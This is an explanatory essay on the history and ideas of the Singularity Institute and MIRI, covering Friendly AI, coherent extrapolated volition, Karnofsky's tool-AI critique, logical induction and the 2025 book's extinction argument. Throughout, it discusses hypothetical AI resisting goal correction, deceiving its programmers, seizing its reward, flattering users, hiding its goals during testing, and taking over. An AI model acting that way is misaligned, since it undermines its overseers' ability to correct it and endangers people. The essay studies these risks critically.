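Yudkowsky often illustrated the danger with an AI trained to make humans smile that fills the solar system with tiny smiling faces. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had suggested training machines to value human happiness, as recognised from faces, voices and body language. In a reply quoted in *Magical Categories*, Hibbard objected that a machine better than people at recognising expressions would not confuse a molecular picture of a smiling face with a happy person. He is right that it could tell them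 apart, but if its training had left it wanting whatever scores highest on a smile detector, knowing the difference would not make it prefer the person. It might also drug real people to make them smile.

### Creating Friendly AI

The institute published its first full proposal, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, in June 2001. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* calls an AI "Friendly" if it is benevolent towards people, and describes the kind of mind that could stay that way. According to the Alignment Forum's *Creating Friendly AI*, the book-length document is about how to design the goal system rather than which goals to put in it.

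Friendliness was to be the AI's only ultimate goal. The AI would value everything else, including its own improvement, only as a subgoal that it predicted would serve Friendliness. For example, an AI that wants people to be healthy will want to produce a vaccine if it believes the vaccine prevents a disease, and will stop wanting to if it learns that the vaccine does not work. This design was meant to stop a subgoal from taking over. In the September 2000 message, Yudkowsky argued that an AI whose goal was to be friendly to humans would deal with human interference by removing the interference rather than the humans.

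That answer is less reassuring if the programmers have described Friendliness wrongly. An AI with a fixed goal will resist anyone who tries to change it, because it would then be less likely to achieve that goal. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat its description of Friendliness as a hypothesis about what the programmers meant, and their statements as evidence. He called this "external reference semantics".

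For example, suppose the AI is 90 per cent sure that its programmers want people to smile and 10 per cent sure that they want people to be well, with smiling only as a sign of it. It proposes a drug that makes everybody grin, and the programmers object. The AI estimates that they would object 90 per cent of the time if they wanted people to be well, but only 1 per cent of the time if they just wanted smiles. Its new confidence that they want people to be well is

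(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.91

One objection has raised it from 10 per cent to 91 per cent, and the AI has a reason to welcome the correction.

The AI would also examine how it came to have its goals, which Yudkowsky called "causal validity semantics". If a programmer typed 10 when she meant 100, an ordinary program would use 10, but a Friendly AI would trace the number to a typing error and discount it. It would also look for the principles behind the programmers' considered opinions, and might reject a prejudice that those principles did not support.

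A self-improving AI also has to keep its goals each time it rewrites itself. It will probably try to, because an AI that wants people to be well will predict that a successor with different goals would do less for them, and so will avoid creating one. However, an AI with mistaken goals would preserve them for the same reason, so it has to pass on its method of correcting its goals as well as the goals themselves. Each rewrite must also be extremely reliable. If each had a 99.9 per cent chance of preserving the goals, they would survive a thousand rewrites only about 37 per cent of the time. By 2004 Yudkowsky was looking for a theory that would let the AI prove, with near certainty, that each change was safe.

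The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who later became the institute's director of research, objected that this approach created an artificial hierarchy of values. He preferred to combine some explicit programming with teaching through experience. People do not derive everything they care about from one supreme goal, which supports his objection. But an AI that learned its values from experience might learn the wrong ones, and Goertzel's method does not by itself give it a reason to accept correction.

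A more serious difficulty is that evidence can only help the AI choose between hypotheses it has already considered. If it has never thought of the right description of human welfare, the programmers' objections will lead it to the least bad of the wrong ones. The AI also needs to know which features of the programmers' behaviour count as evidence, or it may learn to win their approval by deceiving them. The document describes what a correctable mind should do, but nobody could have used it to write a program for such a mind.

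In 2004 Yudkowsky said that his earlier theory of Friendly AI had not come close to being right, though he could see in it the foundations of his next proposal. He also thought the risk of an AI that was not Friendly would grow over time, because faster computers let people with less understanding build a powerful AI by trial and error but do nothing to make it Friendly.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

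An AI that defers to its programmers' intentions is only as good as those intentions. Yudkowsky called programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no more say than anyone else, and he did not trust anyone, including himself, to write a permanent list of moral principles. In May 2004 he proposed that the AI work out what humanity as a whole would want. He first called this "collective volition" and soon renamed it "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV).

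Yudkowsky starts with **volition**. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, as Yudkowsky uses the word, is to have box B.

**Extrapolated** means that the AI predicts what people would want if they "knew more", "thought faster" (which also covers thinking better), were more like the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". Under the third condition, someone who hates his neighbour but wishes he did not would lose the hatred. The last condition is there because people develop their values by living and arguing with others. People's own wishes also decide which of their desires the AI should include in the prediction.

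**Coherent** means that the AI acts only where these predicted wishes agree. Agreement counts for more when people feel strongly, and for less when their wishes contradict themselves ("muddle") or when the AI cannot predict them ("spread"). The AI should also be more cautious the harder it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as he or she is now ("distance").

For example, in a village of 100 people, sixty might want a dam because floods reach their houses, while forty oppose it, saying it would flood their fields.

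| What the AI assumes | Want the dam | Want an embankment | Want neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| The villagers as they are | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| They knew more: 45 supporters learn that the dam would soon fill with silt | 15 | 0 | 85 |
| They thought faster: 70 people think of an embankment that protects the houses and spares the fields | 15 | 70 | 15 |
| They were who they wish to be: 12 people stop opposing flood defences out of spite towards a neighbour | 15 | 82 | 3 |
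| They had grown up farther together: 11 builders who wanted work on the dam agree to build the embankment | 4 | 93 | 3 |

Nobody asked for the embankment at the start, but 93 people would want it by the end. So many would agree because I chose disagreements that rest on ignorance, haste and spite. If the forty opponents believed that the river was sacred, and would still believe it however much they learned, the villagers' wishes would not cohere and the AI should leave the decision to the villagers.

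CEV would take into account how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky wrote that a weak, muddled preference among 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one among 10 per cent. He gave no formula, but if we score the weak preference at 0.1 a person and the strong one at 0.9, then in a group of 100 the 60 people have a total of 6 and the 10 people have 9. He also wanted it to be easier to prevent something than to make it happen, so thirty villagers who would be horrified to see a graveyard under water might be enough to stop the dam, even though the same number could not get one built.

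Yudkowsky meant CEV only as an "initial dynamic", a first procedure that could replace itself. If people's extrapolated wishes favoured a constitution, a different kind of AI or no AI at all, they would get that instead. He wanted to start with humanity as a whole, not with a separate AI for each person, because a collective procedure could later give everyone individual control, but after that no procedure would remain for changing the rules between individuals.

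### What could go wrong with it

The wishes may never cohere. Yudkowsky replied that many disagreements rest on factual mistakes, and that hatreds tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up. His example was that Israelis and Palestinians may hate each other, but Gandhi loved everyone. This argument is encouraging, but it isn't evidence that the wishes would converge. If they did not, he wanted the AI to stop safely and visibly instead of forcing an answer. That is sensible for the AI, but humanity would still need some other protection from the next project.

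They might also cohere on something terrible. Yudkowsky considered the possibility that only 20 per cent of people are really kind, and that the rest would vote to let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. When a reader asked why the AI should not just guarantee certain rights, Yudkowsky answered that this would amount to the programmers taking over the world, and that if he wrote down ten rights he would get at least three wrong. He has a point about the wording of rights, but a ban on torture seems much safer than he allows. A programmer who leaves it out also makes a choice for everybody, including the victims, who would have no vote.

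Yudkowsky's safeguard was a "Last Judge", a person who might look at the predicted result and answer only yes or no. The programmers could switch the AI off but not steer it, and they could try perhaps three versions of the procedure before they would just be picking the result they liked. But he also argued that even a good future would contain things that horrify us, as the United States of 2000 would have horrified many Americans of 1800. The judge would therefore have to tell moral progress from a malfunction when both look appalling, a task CEV was supposed to make unnecessary.

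Another problem is that the result of the extrapolation may depend on the order in which people learn things, which the phrase "knew more" does not specify. Someone who learns about factory farming before reading moral philosophy may end up with different values from someone who does the reverse. Yudkowsky acknowledged that different reasonable starting procedures might lead to different stable answers, and was willing to accept any answer that was good enough. He was also unsure whether an AI could predict people accurately without simulating them in so much detail that the simulations were conscious.

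Others at the institute developed the idea further. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, presented it as an alternative to programming in any particular moral theory. Muehlhauser and Helm, in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, argued that human values are too hard to specify directly and recommended theories of this kind, based on what people would want under better conditions.

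Yudkowsky wrote that his essay on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) was already obsolete after two days, because he had confused a procedure for choosing humanity's future with a description of a pleasant future to live in. He now thought that some of his rules about agreement belonged only to the description. He kept the central idea and added that the text was not far from the mark, so LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* is a little misleading when it reports that he considered CEV obsolete almost as soon as he had published it.

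Yudkowsky later criticised the use of CEV more harshly than the ideal itself. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that building an AI to carry out CEV was unworkable as a first attempt, because human values are too complex to get right the first time.

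## What did the Singularity Institute achieve before it changed its name in 2013?

By 2004 Yudkowsky had described what a Friendly AI should do, but nobody could program one. In April 2003 he had told a mailing list that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he was planning a book on rationality to attract talented people. Over the next nine years the institute put more effort into finding supporters and researchers than into designing an AI.

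### Leaders, money and a theft

Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004. According to Timelines, the institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, which brought it closer to technology companies and their wealthy founders. Michael Vassar became president in February 2009, just after Emerson left. Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 with no management experience and was executive director by November.

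The institute's official purpose changed too, moving away from building an AI. Until 2006 it was to create a Friendly, self-improving AI. The May 2007 version was to develop "safe, stable, and self-modifying" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work. The 2010 version put theory first, and added supporting other researchers and improving humanity's chances of surviving new technology. The 2013 version began with research, public awareness and advice, and listed building a smarter-than-human intelligence last, to be done only "as necessary".

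For a few years the institute also supported a more ordinary AI project. Ben Goertzel became its director of research in September 2007, and in July 2008 it helped him found OpenCog, an open-source attempt to build AGI. This was an odd choice because the institute thought most such attempts were dangerous, and especially odd because Goertzel rejected Yudkowsky's approach to Friendliness.

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, offered to match donations to the institute up to $100,000 between December 2005 and February 2006, and joined its board of advisors before the drive ended. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, and Edwin Evans offered to match up to $125,000 in the winter of 2010 to 2011. If donors used up both offers, the drives raised $200,000 and $250,000, including the matching funds. The institute's budget for 2009 was $541,080.

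In November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey, discovered that somebody had stolen $118,803, or 22 per cent of that year's budget. Muehlhauser blamed two former employees in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012), his answer to a critical review by Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Timelines attributes the theft to one former contractor, but Muehlhauser is the better source because the institute had just won court judgments against both former employees. They had to repay everything, but by July 2012 the institute had recovered only several thousand dollars. It had also closed some of its bank accounts, and at least three staff members and an outside treasurer now checked the rest.

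The board had expected news of the theft to put donors off. A commenter under *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* explained that the board reported it anyway, partly because embezzlers often move from charity to charity until one charity goes to the authorities. Other readers were more worried that no outside accountant audited the books. Yudkowsky replied that audits became standard at $2 million a year and that the institute received less than that.

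### The Singularity Summits

The institute's best-known activity was the Singularity Summit, an annual conference it co-founded. The talks covered AI and other subjects such as robotics, links between brains and computers, and regenerative medicine.

| Date | Place | Speakers included |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2006 | Stanford University | Ray Kurzweil, Douglas Hofstadter, Nick Bostrom |
| 8–9 September 2007 | San Francisco | Rodney Brooks, Peter Norvig |
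| 25 October 2008 | San Jose | Vernor Vinge, Ray Kurzweil |
| 3–4 October 2009 | New York | David Chalmers, Stephen Wolfram |
| 14–15 August 2010 | San Francisco | Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, founders of DeepMind |
| 15–16 October 2011 | New York | Peter Thiel, Ken Jennings |
| 13–14 October 2012 | San Francisco | Daniel Kahneman, Steven Pinker, Ray Kurzweil |

Muehlhauser credited the Summit with bringing in Tomer Kagan, who became a donor and board member, and Chalmers, whose 2010 paper grew out of his talk there. Chalmers was a valuable recruit because his paper introduced many academic philosophers to the subject. But two examples from seven conferences are weak evidence that the Summit recruited well, and many of the speakers did not share the institute's concerns. Tallinn told Karnofsky, in an exchange published by GiveWell (2011), that he valued the Summit mainly as a place to discuss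 and spread ideas.

### Blogs, a novel and papers

Robin Hanson started the blog *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote for it regularly. They argued there in late 2008 about how fast an intelligence explosion would be. In February 2009 Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a community blog about rationality, and by April he had finished the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning, morality and AI. A year later he began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial novel whose hero thinks like a scientist.

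There is better evidence that these writings attracted people. From 2009 the institute invited visiting fellows for several weeks at a time, and Timelines reports that many had discovered it through LessWrong. Muehlhauser wrote for the site before he became an intern. At least four major donors in 2013 had first come across the institute through the Harry Potter story. Nobody knows how many of these people would have found the institute anyway, or how many readers the writings put off.

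The papers had fewer readers, but some were influential. Yudkowsky wrote two chapters for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), and in December 2009 the third edition of the leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, discussed Friendly AI for the first time. Norvig had spoken at the 2007 Summit, so the conference may also have contributed to this.

The institute also reportedly persuaded individual researchers. Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, who led work on AGI at Google, telling AI developers that they should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it’s annoying to admit that he’s right". Yudkowsky reported that Marcus Hutter had changed his mind about AIXI, his mathematical description of an ideal reward-seeking AI, and accepted after discussions with institute staff that it would kill its users and seize control of its own reward. Both reports come from supporters. As a reader commented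 under Muehlhauser's reply, there was no evidence that anybody likely to build a dangerous AI had decided not to.

### Karnofsky's review

Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell to find the charities that do the most good with each donation. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he wrote that the risks of AI deserved serious discussion and that it was a shame so many people laughed at them. But he did not think the institute was a strong choice for donors.

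Karnofsky interviewed the Singularity Institute's staff in February 2011. According to his notes (Karnofsky, 2011), one of their projects was Vassar's "Persistent Problems Group", a proposed panel of well-known experts who would make sense of the research on popular subjects such as diet. This had little obvious connection with AI. Karnofsky also got the impression that the institute had no use for more money, though its representatives later said that it did.

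He published his full review on LessWrong on 11 May 2012. He advised people who cared about existential risk to put their money in a fund for future projects instead of giving it to the institute. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply and received about 14,000. The review became the most popular post in the history of the site, which Yudkowsky had founded.

Karnofsky first objected that the institute's own plan was extremely dangerous. Even if it built an AI far more intelligent than people, with a formal argument for its Friendliness that 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. The argument might use a faulty definition of safety, the AI's goals might have terrible unforeseen consequences, or the AI might misunderstand the world. Complicated plans usually fail without feedback, he argued, and this one would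 rely entirely on an untested theory.

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), Yudkowsky answered that a proof would not guarantee safety, and that the hard part was choosing the right thing to prove. He asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that 100 capable people would miss something, since human wishes are complicated but not infinitely so. He said he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years and no penalty for a wrong guess, which was a large concession because the plan allowed only one guess. Yudkowsky has since become at least as pessimistic as Karnofsky was.

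Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI was very hard, but thought that not trying would be worse. If an AI would go wrong 99 per cent of the time without a theory of Friendliness and 90 per cent with one, the theory would raise the chance of success tenfold, although disaster would still be nine times as likely as success. Karnofsky's estimate was therefore a reason to abandon the work only if there was a safer alternative, and he thought there was.

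### Tools and agents

Karnofsky's alternative was an AI that works like Google Maps. The program compares possible routes, scores them and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. He called such a program a tool. An agent begins in the same way but ends differently:

1. Both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data.
2. A tool then explains the result to the user, whereas an agent carries out the action.

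He expected AGI to be a tool by default, because most software already worked this way, and he complained that the institute had hardly discussed the possibility. Unlike a dangerous mind locked in a box, a tool would want nothing, so it would have no reason to deceive anyone, and people could use it to study how to build a safe agent.

Yudkowsky replied that such a machine would be much harder to make safe than it sounded. It could not examine every possible plan, so it would need shortcuts, and its answers would depend on those shortcuts as well as on the goal. It would also have to explain plans that people might be unable to check. For example, a full explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue moved a pawn would include a search through billions of positions.

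Telling the machine to make its explanations clear and accurate brings other dangers. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine tells him he will certainly die soon. He then kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate. The machine had no aim of hurting him, but it chose its answer by a measure that left out his welfare, and that answer changed what he did.

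He also denied that most software waits for human approval. Cars adjust their own fuel mixture, and trading programs buy shares in microseconds. People overestimate the share of software that offers them choices because they do not see the programs that act without asking. He argued that whichever kind of AI people built, they would need specialists who could tell from the mathematics how it would behave.

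Karnofsky then made a more precise proposal in the comments, using AIXI. Programmers would have the program calculate a plan and print it in readable form, but give the program no means of carrying it out. They would question the program about the consequences, adjust its goal until the plan looked safe, and only then act on it. After enough successes they could automate more of the process.

Yudkowsky answered that AIXI's formula refers only to what the machine observes. Programmers can tell it to maximise a number on a screen but not the number of healthy people, because they do not know how its internal models represent people. This is a good objection to using AIXI, but not to Karnofsky's general method of testing a system before trusting it.

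The AI agents now in wide use show that Karnofsky was right to treat choosing an action and carrying it out as separate steps. A language model produces only text, and a fairly short program can turn it into an agent by running the commands in that text and feeding back the results. But the separation is a weak safeguard, because anyone who can use the model can add such a program. Tallinn had warned Karnofsky in 2011 that connecting a trivial program with a measurable goal to a question-answering machine could be enough to cause a disaster.

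Muehlhauser was right about the incentives. He wrote that even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh might build an agent, because agents are more powerful. Companies built agents sooner than his example suggested. Many programming agents ask for permission before they run a command, but users often turn these requests off because they slow the work down.

Systems that only talk have also had problems of the kind Yudkowsky described. Developers train chatbots partly on people's approval, which can teach them to flatter. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 because it flattered users too much.

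However, developers created these systems by releasing fairly weak versions, watching them go wrong and correcting them, much as Karnofsky recommended. The institute had expected developers to write down a goal for the AI to maximise. Correcting systems after release has worked reasonably well for mistakes that people can see and repair. It would be much less reliable for an AI that could hide its faults during testing, or do irreversible damage the first time it failed.

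### Did the institute need a sudden jump?

Karnofsky also thought the institute's scenario depended on too many things going a particular way. Its theory of Friendliness would matter most if AI suddenly jumped from narrow skills to general intelligence. If specialised programs improved gradually instead, they might change the world so much that earlier work on Friendliness became useless, like an attempt to design Facebook before the internet existed. He added that programmers often judge a program's intelligence by how helpful it is, so a successful AI might turn out Friendly without any separate theory.

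Muehlhauser replied that the case for the institute's work needed no sudden jump:

1. Machines will eventually do most tasks, because they are easier to copy and modify than people.
2. They will not necessarily do what people want.
3. Research can make it more likely that they will.
4. The research may take a long time, so it should start now.

He argued that the change might be fast even without an intelligence explosion. If computers became powerful enough for AI long before anyone wrote the software, the first working program could become ten billion programs as quickly as people could copy it.

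His argument is much easier to accept than the institute's older one, but it proves less. It shows that somebody should study the problem, not that a theory written in 2012 would fit the machines people eventually built. Karnofsky was right to doubt that it would, but only partly right about helpfulness. Although training language models to be helpful has made them more useful and better behaved, a helpful system can still help the wrong person or pursue a badly chosen goal.

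### Was the institute competent?

The second half of the review, reprinted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique*, was about the organisation. Karnofsky said he liked the sincerity of its people, but he saw no achievements that suited them to such an ambitious task. Muehlhauser conceded much of this:

| Karnofsky's complaint | Muehlhauser's reply |
|---|---|
| The institute had written a great deal without arguing its case clearly. | True. Clear writing takes time and money, and several papers were on the way. |
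| It had few impressive endorsements, and even Thiel and Kurzweil seemed to disagree with its main ideas. | Generally true. The institute had not tried very hard to get any. |
| It avoided tests of its ability, such as making a product that people would pay for. | Products would distract from its work, but it should test itself where it could. |
| Its staff thought themselves unusually rational without good evidence. | They were more rational than most people, but had often overestimated themselves. |
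| It spent most of its time on blogs and rationality training instead of AI. | It had to attract donors and mathematicians before it could form a research team. |

The last reply matters most because it defends nearly everything the institute had done since 2004. Muehlhauser estimated that a serious research team would cost at least a few million dollars a year, several times the 2009 budget, so it was reasonable to recruit supporters first. But a group that always needs more supporters before it can begin its research may postpone that research indefinitely, and the institute had already existed for twelve years.

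Muehlhauser's account of the institute's management was harsher than Karnofsky's. He said he had solved most problems by reading what experts recommended and following their advice, much of which was in a beginner's guide to running a charity. When he telephoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments under Muehlhauser's reply that he had never claimed to be good at managing people and had kept trying to find others to do it.

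Muehlhauser thought it would be easier to reform the institute than to start a new one, because it already had donors, a community and experience with an unusual subject. He admitted that it also had a bad reputation in some places, which a new organisation would not have.

### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Supporters often told Karnofsky that the institute deserved money even if it was very unlikely to succeed, because so much was at stake. He called this a form of "Pascal's Mugging". In that thought experiment, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an unimaginably large reward in return. You do not believe him, but a large enough reward, multiplied by even a tiny probability that he is telling the truth, seems to oblige you to hand over the wallet.

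Karnofsky had already raised this worry in 2010, in the comments on his post for GiveWell, and the philosopher Nick Beckstead had answered with a comparison to voting. In some American states, one vote has about a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet few people think this makes voting irrational. In a world of seven billion people, reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would save 70 million expected lives, so a one-in-ten-million chance of achieving that reduction is worth seven lives, before counting future generations. Beckstead admitted that voters can rely on millions of others to vote too, whereas few people were working to reduce the risk of extinction.

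Karnofsky replied the next day that he objected to acting on a small probability that nobody could estimate, when the only reason not to call it zero was that people are bad at imagining numbers that small. He did not object to small probabilities as such, and would pay to prevent a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figures.

In 2012 Muehlhauser said that the institute did not rely on tiny probabilities, because it thought a large impact was fairly likely. Yudkowsky added that large consequences alone do not make a claim improbable. Ordinary physics predicts global warming, for example, even though its consequences would be enormous.

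Both replies are right about the danger, but a donor also needs to know how likely the institute is to reduce it. An AI catastrophe could be quite likely, and a donation to the institute could still do almost nothing to prevent it. Karnofsky's doubts about the institute's competence were therefore more damaging than his worry about Pascal's Mugging. He later changed his mind about much of the review.

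### The sale and the new name

The institute was already giving up some activities that Karnofsky thought unrelated to its goals. In May 2012 it announced that its rationality training had become a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. In November it held its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection, where researchers studied how an AI could reason reliably about uncertain facts and about itself.

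On 6 December 2012, Singularity University, a Silicon Valley training organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded, announced it had acquired the Summit. Timelines records that some commentators welcomed the sale because the institute could concentrate on research, while others feared that the conference would no longer focus on the distant future. The institute also agreed to give up its name so that people would not confuse it with Singularity University.

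The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 30 January 2013. Timelines' overview dates the change to 2012, but its dated entry and MIRI's history give 2013. The new name described the research the institute now wanted to do and fitted Muehlhauser's argument that advanced AI would be dangerous with or without an intelligence explosion.

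## What has the institute done since 2013 as MIRI?

Muehlhauser had told Karnofsky that the institute had to find supporters before it could pay for a research team. After becoming MIRI in 2013, it began to hire one. The team published mathematics for about five years and then worked mostly in private. In 2020 its leaders concluded that they were unlikely to succeed in time. Since 2023 MIRI has put most of its effort into persuading the public and governments to stop the development of superintelligence.

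### Why MIRI studied ideal reasoners

MIRI's mission during its research years, as quoted on the EA Forum, was to develop "formal tools for the clean design and analysis of general-purpose AI systems". Its researchers did not expect anyone to run these tools as programs. They compared the work to the early theory of computer chess. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a computer with unlimited time could play perfectly by following every possible game to its end. No computer can do that, but programmers can use the description to understand what a practical chess program should approximate. Nobody had a similar description of a machine that reasons about the whole world, including itself.

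One gap concerned self-improvement. Yudkowsky had wanted an AI that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is safe. Its successor would follow the same rule and use the same system of proof, so to approve the successor, the AI must be confident that whatever this system proves is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem showing that a system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only when it can already prove the statement itself. A system that could do this for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. So an AI that insists on proof cannot, in the obvious way, approve a successor that reasons as well as it does.

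MIRI held workshops on such problems, and its MIRIx programme paid for groups elsewhere to run their own. The best-known result came in 2016.

### Logical induction

Good, who described the intelligence explosion, had also noticed in 1950 that ordinary probability theory cannot describe a reasoner who has not finished thinking, because it leaves no room for doubt about anything that enough calculation could settle. If you have not calculated the 87,653rd digit of pi, it seems sensible to give a 10 per cent chance that it is a 7. But probability theory requires you to be at least as sure of a statement as you are of anything that implies it. If the digit is a 7, the rules of arithmetic imply that it is, so you should be as sure of it as you are of those rules.

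*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) offered a partial solution based on a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell that share, so a probability of 30 per cent means a price of 30 cents.

Traders can make money from the reasoner's bad beliefs. Suppose the reasoner prices shares in "this program prints 0" and "this program prints 1" at 60 cents each. A trader sells it both shares for $1.20. At most one can pay out its $1, so the trader makes at least 20 cents without knowing what the program prints. If the reasoner repeats the mistake with new programs, the trader's profit has no limit. To prevent this, the reasoner must learn to set prices that add up to no more than $1, even before it can run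 the programs.

A trader can also exploit a bad guess about frequencies. About a tenth of the known digits of pi are 7s. If the reasoner pays 20 cents for each share that pays $1 if a particular digit is a 7, a trader who sells it a thousand of these shares collects $200 and pays out about $100.

The logical induction criterion is that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. "Efficient" means roughly that the time it takes to work out each day's trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues then describe an algorithm that meets the criterion:

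1. For any one trader, there are prices at which that trader does not want to trade.
2. The algorithm goes through a list of traders and combines them into a single large one, adding more of them each day.
3. Each day it sets prices that leave the large trader nothing to exploit.

The paper lists 17 properties that people have wanted from a reasoner of this kind. The researchers designed the algorithm to have just two of them: a computer can run it, and efficient traders cannot exploit it. They prove that ten others follow. For example, the reasoner's beliefs become consistent in the limit. It also expects its future beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones, which is a weaker form of the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for proofs.

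The result is impressive because so much follows from one simple condition. But the guarantees concern the long run. Only unlimited profits count against a reasoner, so it could hold absurd beliefs for the first million days and still meet the criterion. The algorithm is also extremely slow and does not decide which questions are worth thinking about. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Even a perfect theory of reasoning would not explain how to give a machine good goals.

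Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that Karnofsky helped to found, consulted outside reviewers in 2016 who were not very impressed by MIRI's earlier papers. It gave MIRI $500,000 that year. In 2017 it gave $3.75 million, partly because a respected machine-learning researcher had praised logical induction.

### Research behind closed doors

By 2017 AI was improving quickly through neural networks, which were not based on MIRI's theories. According to MIRI, its leaders became more worried that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon, and they started new research that involved more engineering. They hired programmers, including Edward Kmett, well known for his work on the programming language Haskell.

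Timelines records that in 2018 MIRI adopted a policy of "nondisclosed-by-default" research, under which staff would keep a result private unless they had a particular reason to publish it. They worried that a better understanding of how to design AI would help other people build powerful systems sooner. They also wanted to pursue ideas without having to ask whether each one was safe to share.

The worry makes sense if a discovery would speed up dangerous AI more than safety research. If it brought dangerous AI three months closer and a solution to alignment only two months closer, publishing it would leave safety research a month further behind. But nobody can measure these effects beforehand, and outsiders cannot find mistakes in work they have not seen. The lack of outside checking was a serious drawback for a small group whose approach most AI researchers did not share.

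MIRI still published some of its theory. The Embedded Agency essays of 2018 discuss the difficulties facing a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about, and so is smaller than that world and can be changed by it. In 2021 Scott Garrabrant published finite factored sets, a new approach to cause and effect.

In December 2020 Nate Soares, then the executive director, wrote that the research begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Because so much of the work was secret, outsiders still cannot tell whether the ideas were wrong or just needed more time.

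MIRI's leaders had also become pessimistic about everyone else's alignment research. Most of that research was public, so the researchers could dispute this judgement, and MIRI published a series of dialogues with some of them in 2021 and 2022.

### Taking the argument to the public

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, far more people began to discuss the dangers of AI. In March 2023 Yudkowsky published an article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to the training of the most powerful systems. He wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to questions at a White House briefing.

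Malo Bourgon became chief executive in 2023, and Soares became president. In his *Written statement* to a US Senate forum on AI that November, Bourgon (2023) still described MIRI's focus as the technical problem of making smarter-than-human AI safe. MIRI formally changed its strategy in 2024. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* names policymakers as the main audience and asks governments and AI companies to install an "off-switch" so they could shut down AI development if they later decide to. MIRI also set up a technical governance team that year to work out how a halt could operate.

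Yudkowsky and Soares then wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers published in September 2025. MIRI (2025) reports that it reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and that some journalists called it essential while others dismissed it. Its supporters included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the economist Ben Bernanke.

### The argument of the book

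The title is a conditional claim. It concerns a superintelligence that somebody builds with methods like today's and with today's understanding of AI. The argument has six main premises:

1. Machines can become much more capable than people, since nothing suggests that human intelligence is the limit. *The Problem*, an article that sets out the same case, adds that such machines could arrive within a year or two, and that it would be moderately surprising if they were still two decades away.
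2. Developers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them. A training program adjusts billions of numbers until the system's answers score well, but nobody knows what most of the numbers do.
3. Training of this kind produces goals that differ from the ones the developers wanted. Evolution, for example, favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners with almost no energy in them.
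4. A superintelligence could pursue almost any such goal better by taking the resources that people need to live. It would not have to hate anybody.
5. It would win a conflict with humanity, even though nobody can say how.
6. Developers get only one chance. Methods that work on weaker systems have to work the first time on a system that is able to kill everyone.

This is a very confident conclusion for an argument with so many steps. If each premise had a 90 per cent chance of being true, given those before it, the conclusion would have a 53 per cent chance. To be 95 per cent sure of the conclusion, you would need to be more than 99 per cent sure of each premise. However, a 53 per cent chance of extinction would be more than enough reason not to build the machine, so the advice not to build it would be justified with much less confidence than the title expresses.

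### Do the premises hold?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book offers too little empirical evidence. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a financial interest in the dispute, but the complaint deserves a reply. Bad behaviour by an AI would fit the book's predictions, and good behaviour could be explained as the AI hiding its goals until it is strong enough to act. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* does warn that a superintelligent adversary would not reveal its intentions.

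Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the book that some outcomes are easier to predict than the steps leading to them. Anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt, even though nobody can say where each molecule will go. This is a good answer to people who demand a detailed account of how humanity would lose, but it does not show what goals training produces.

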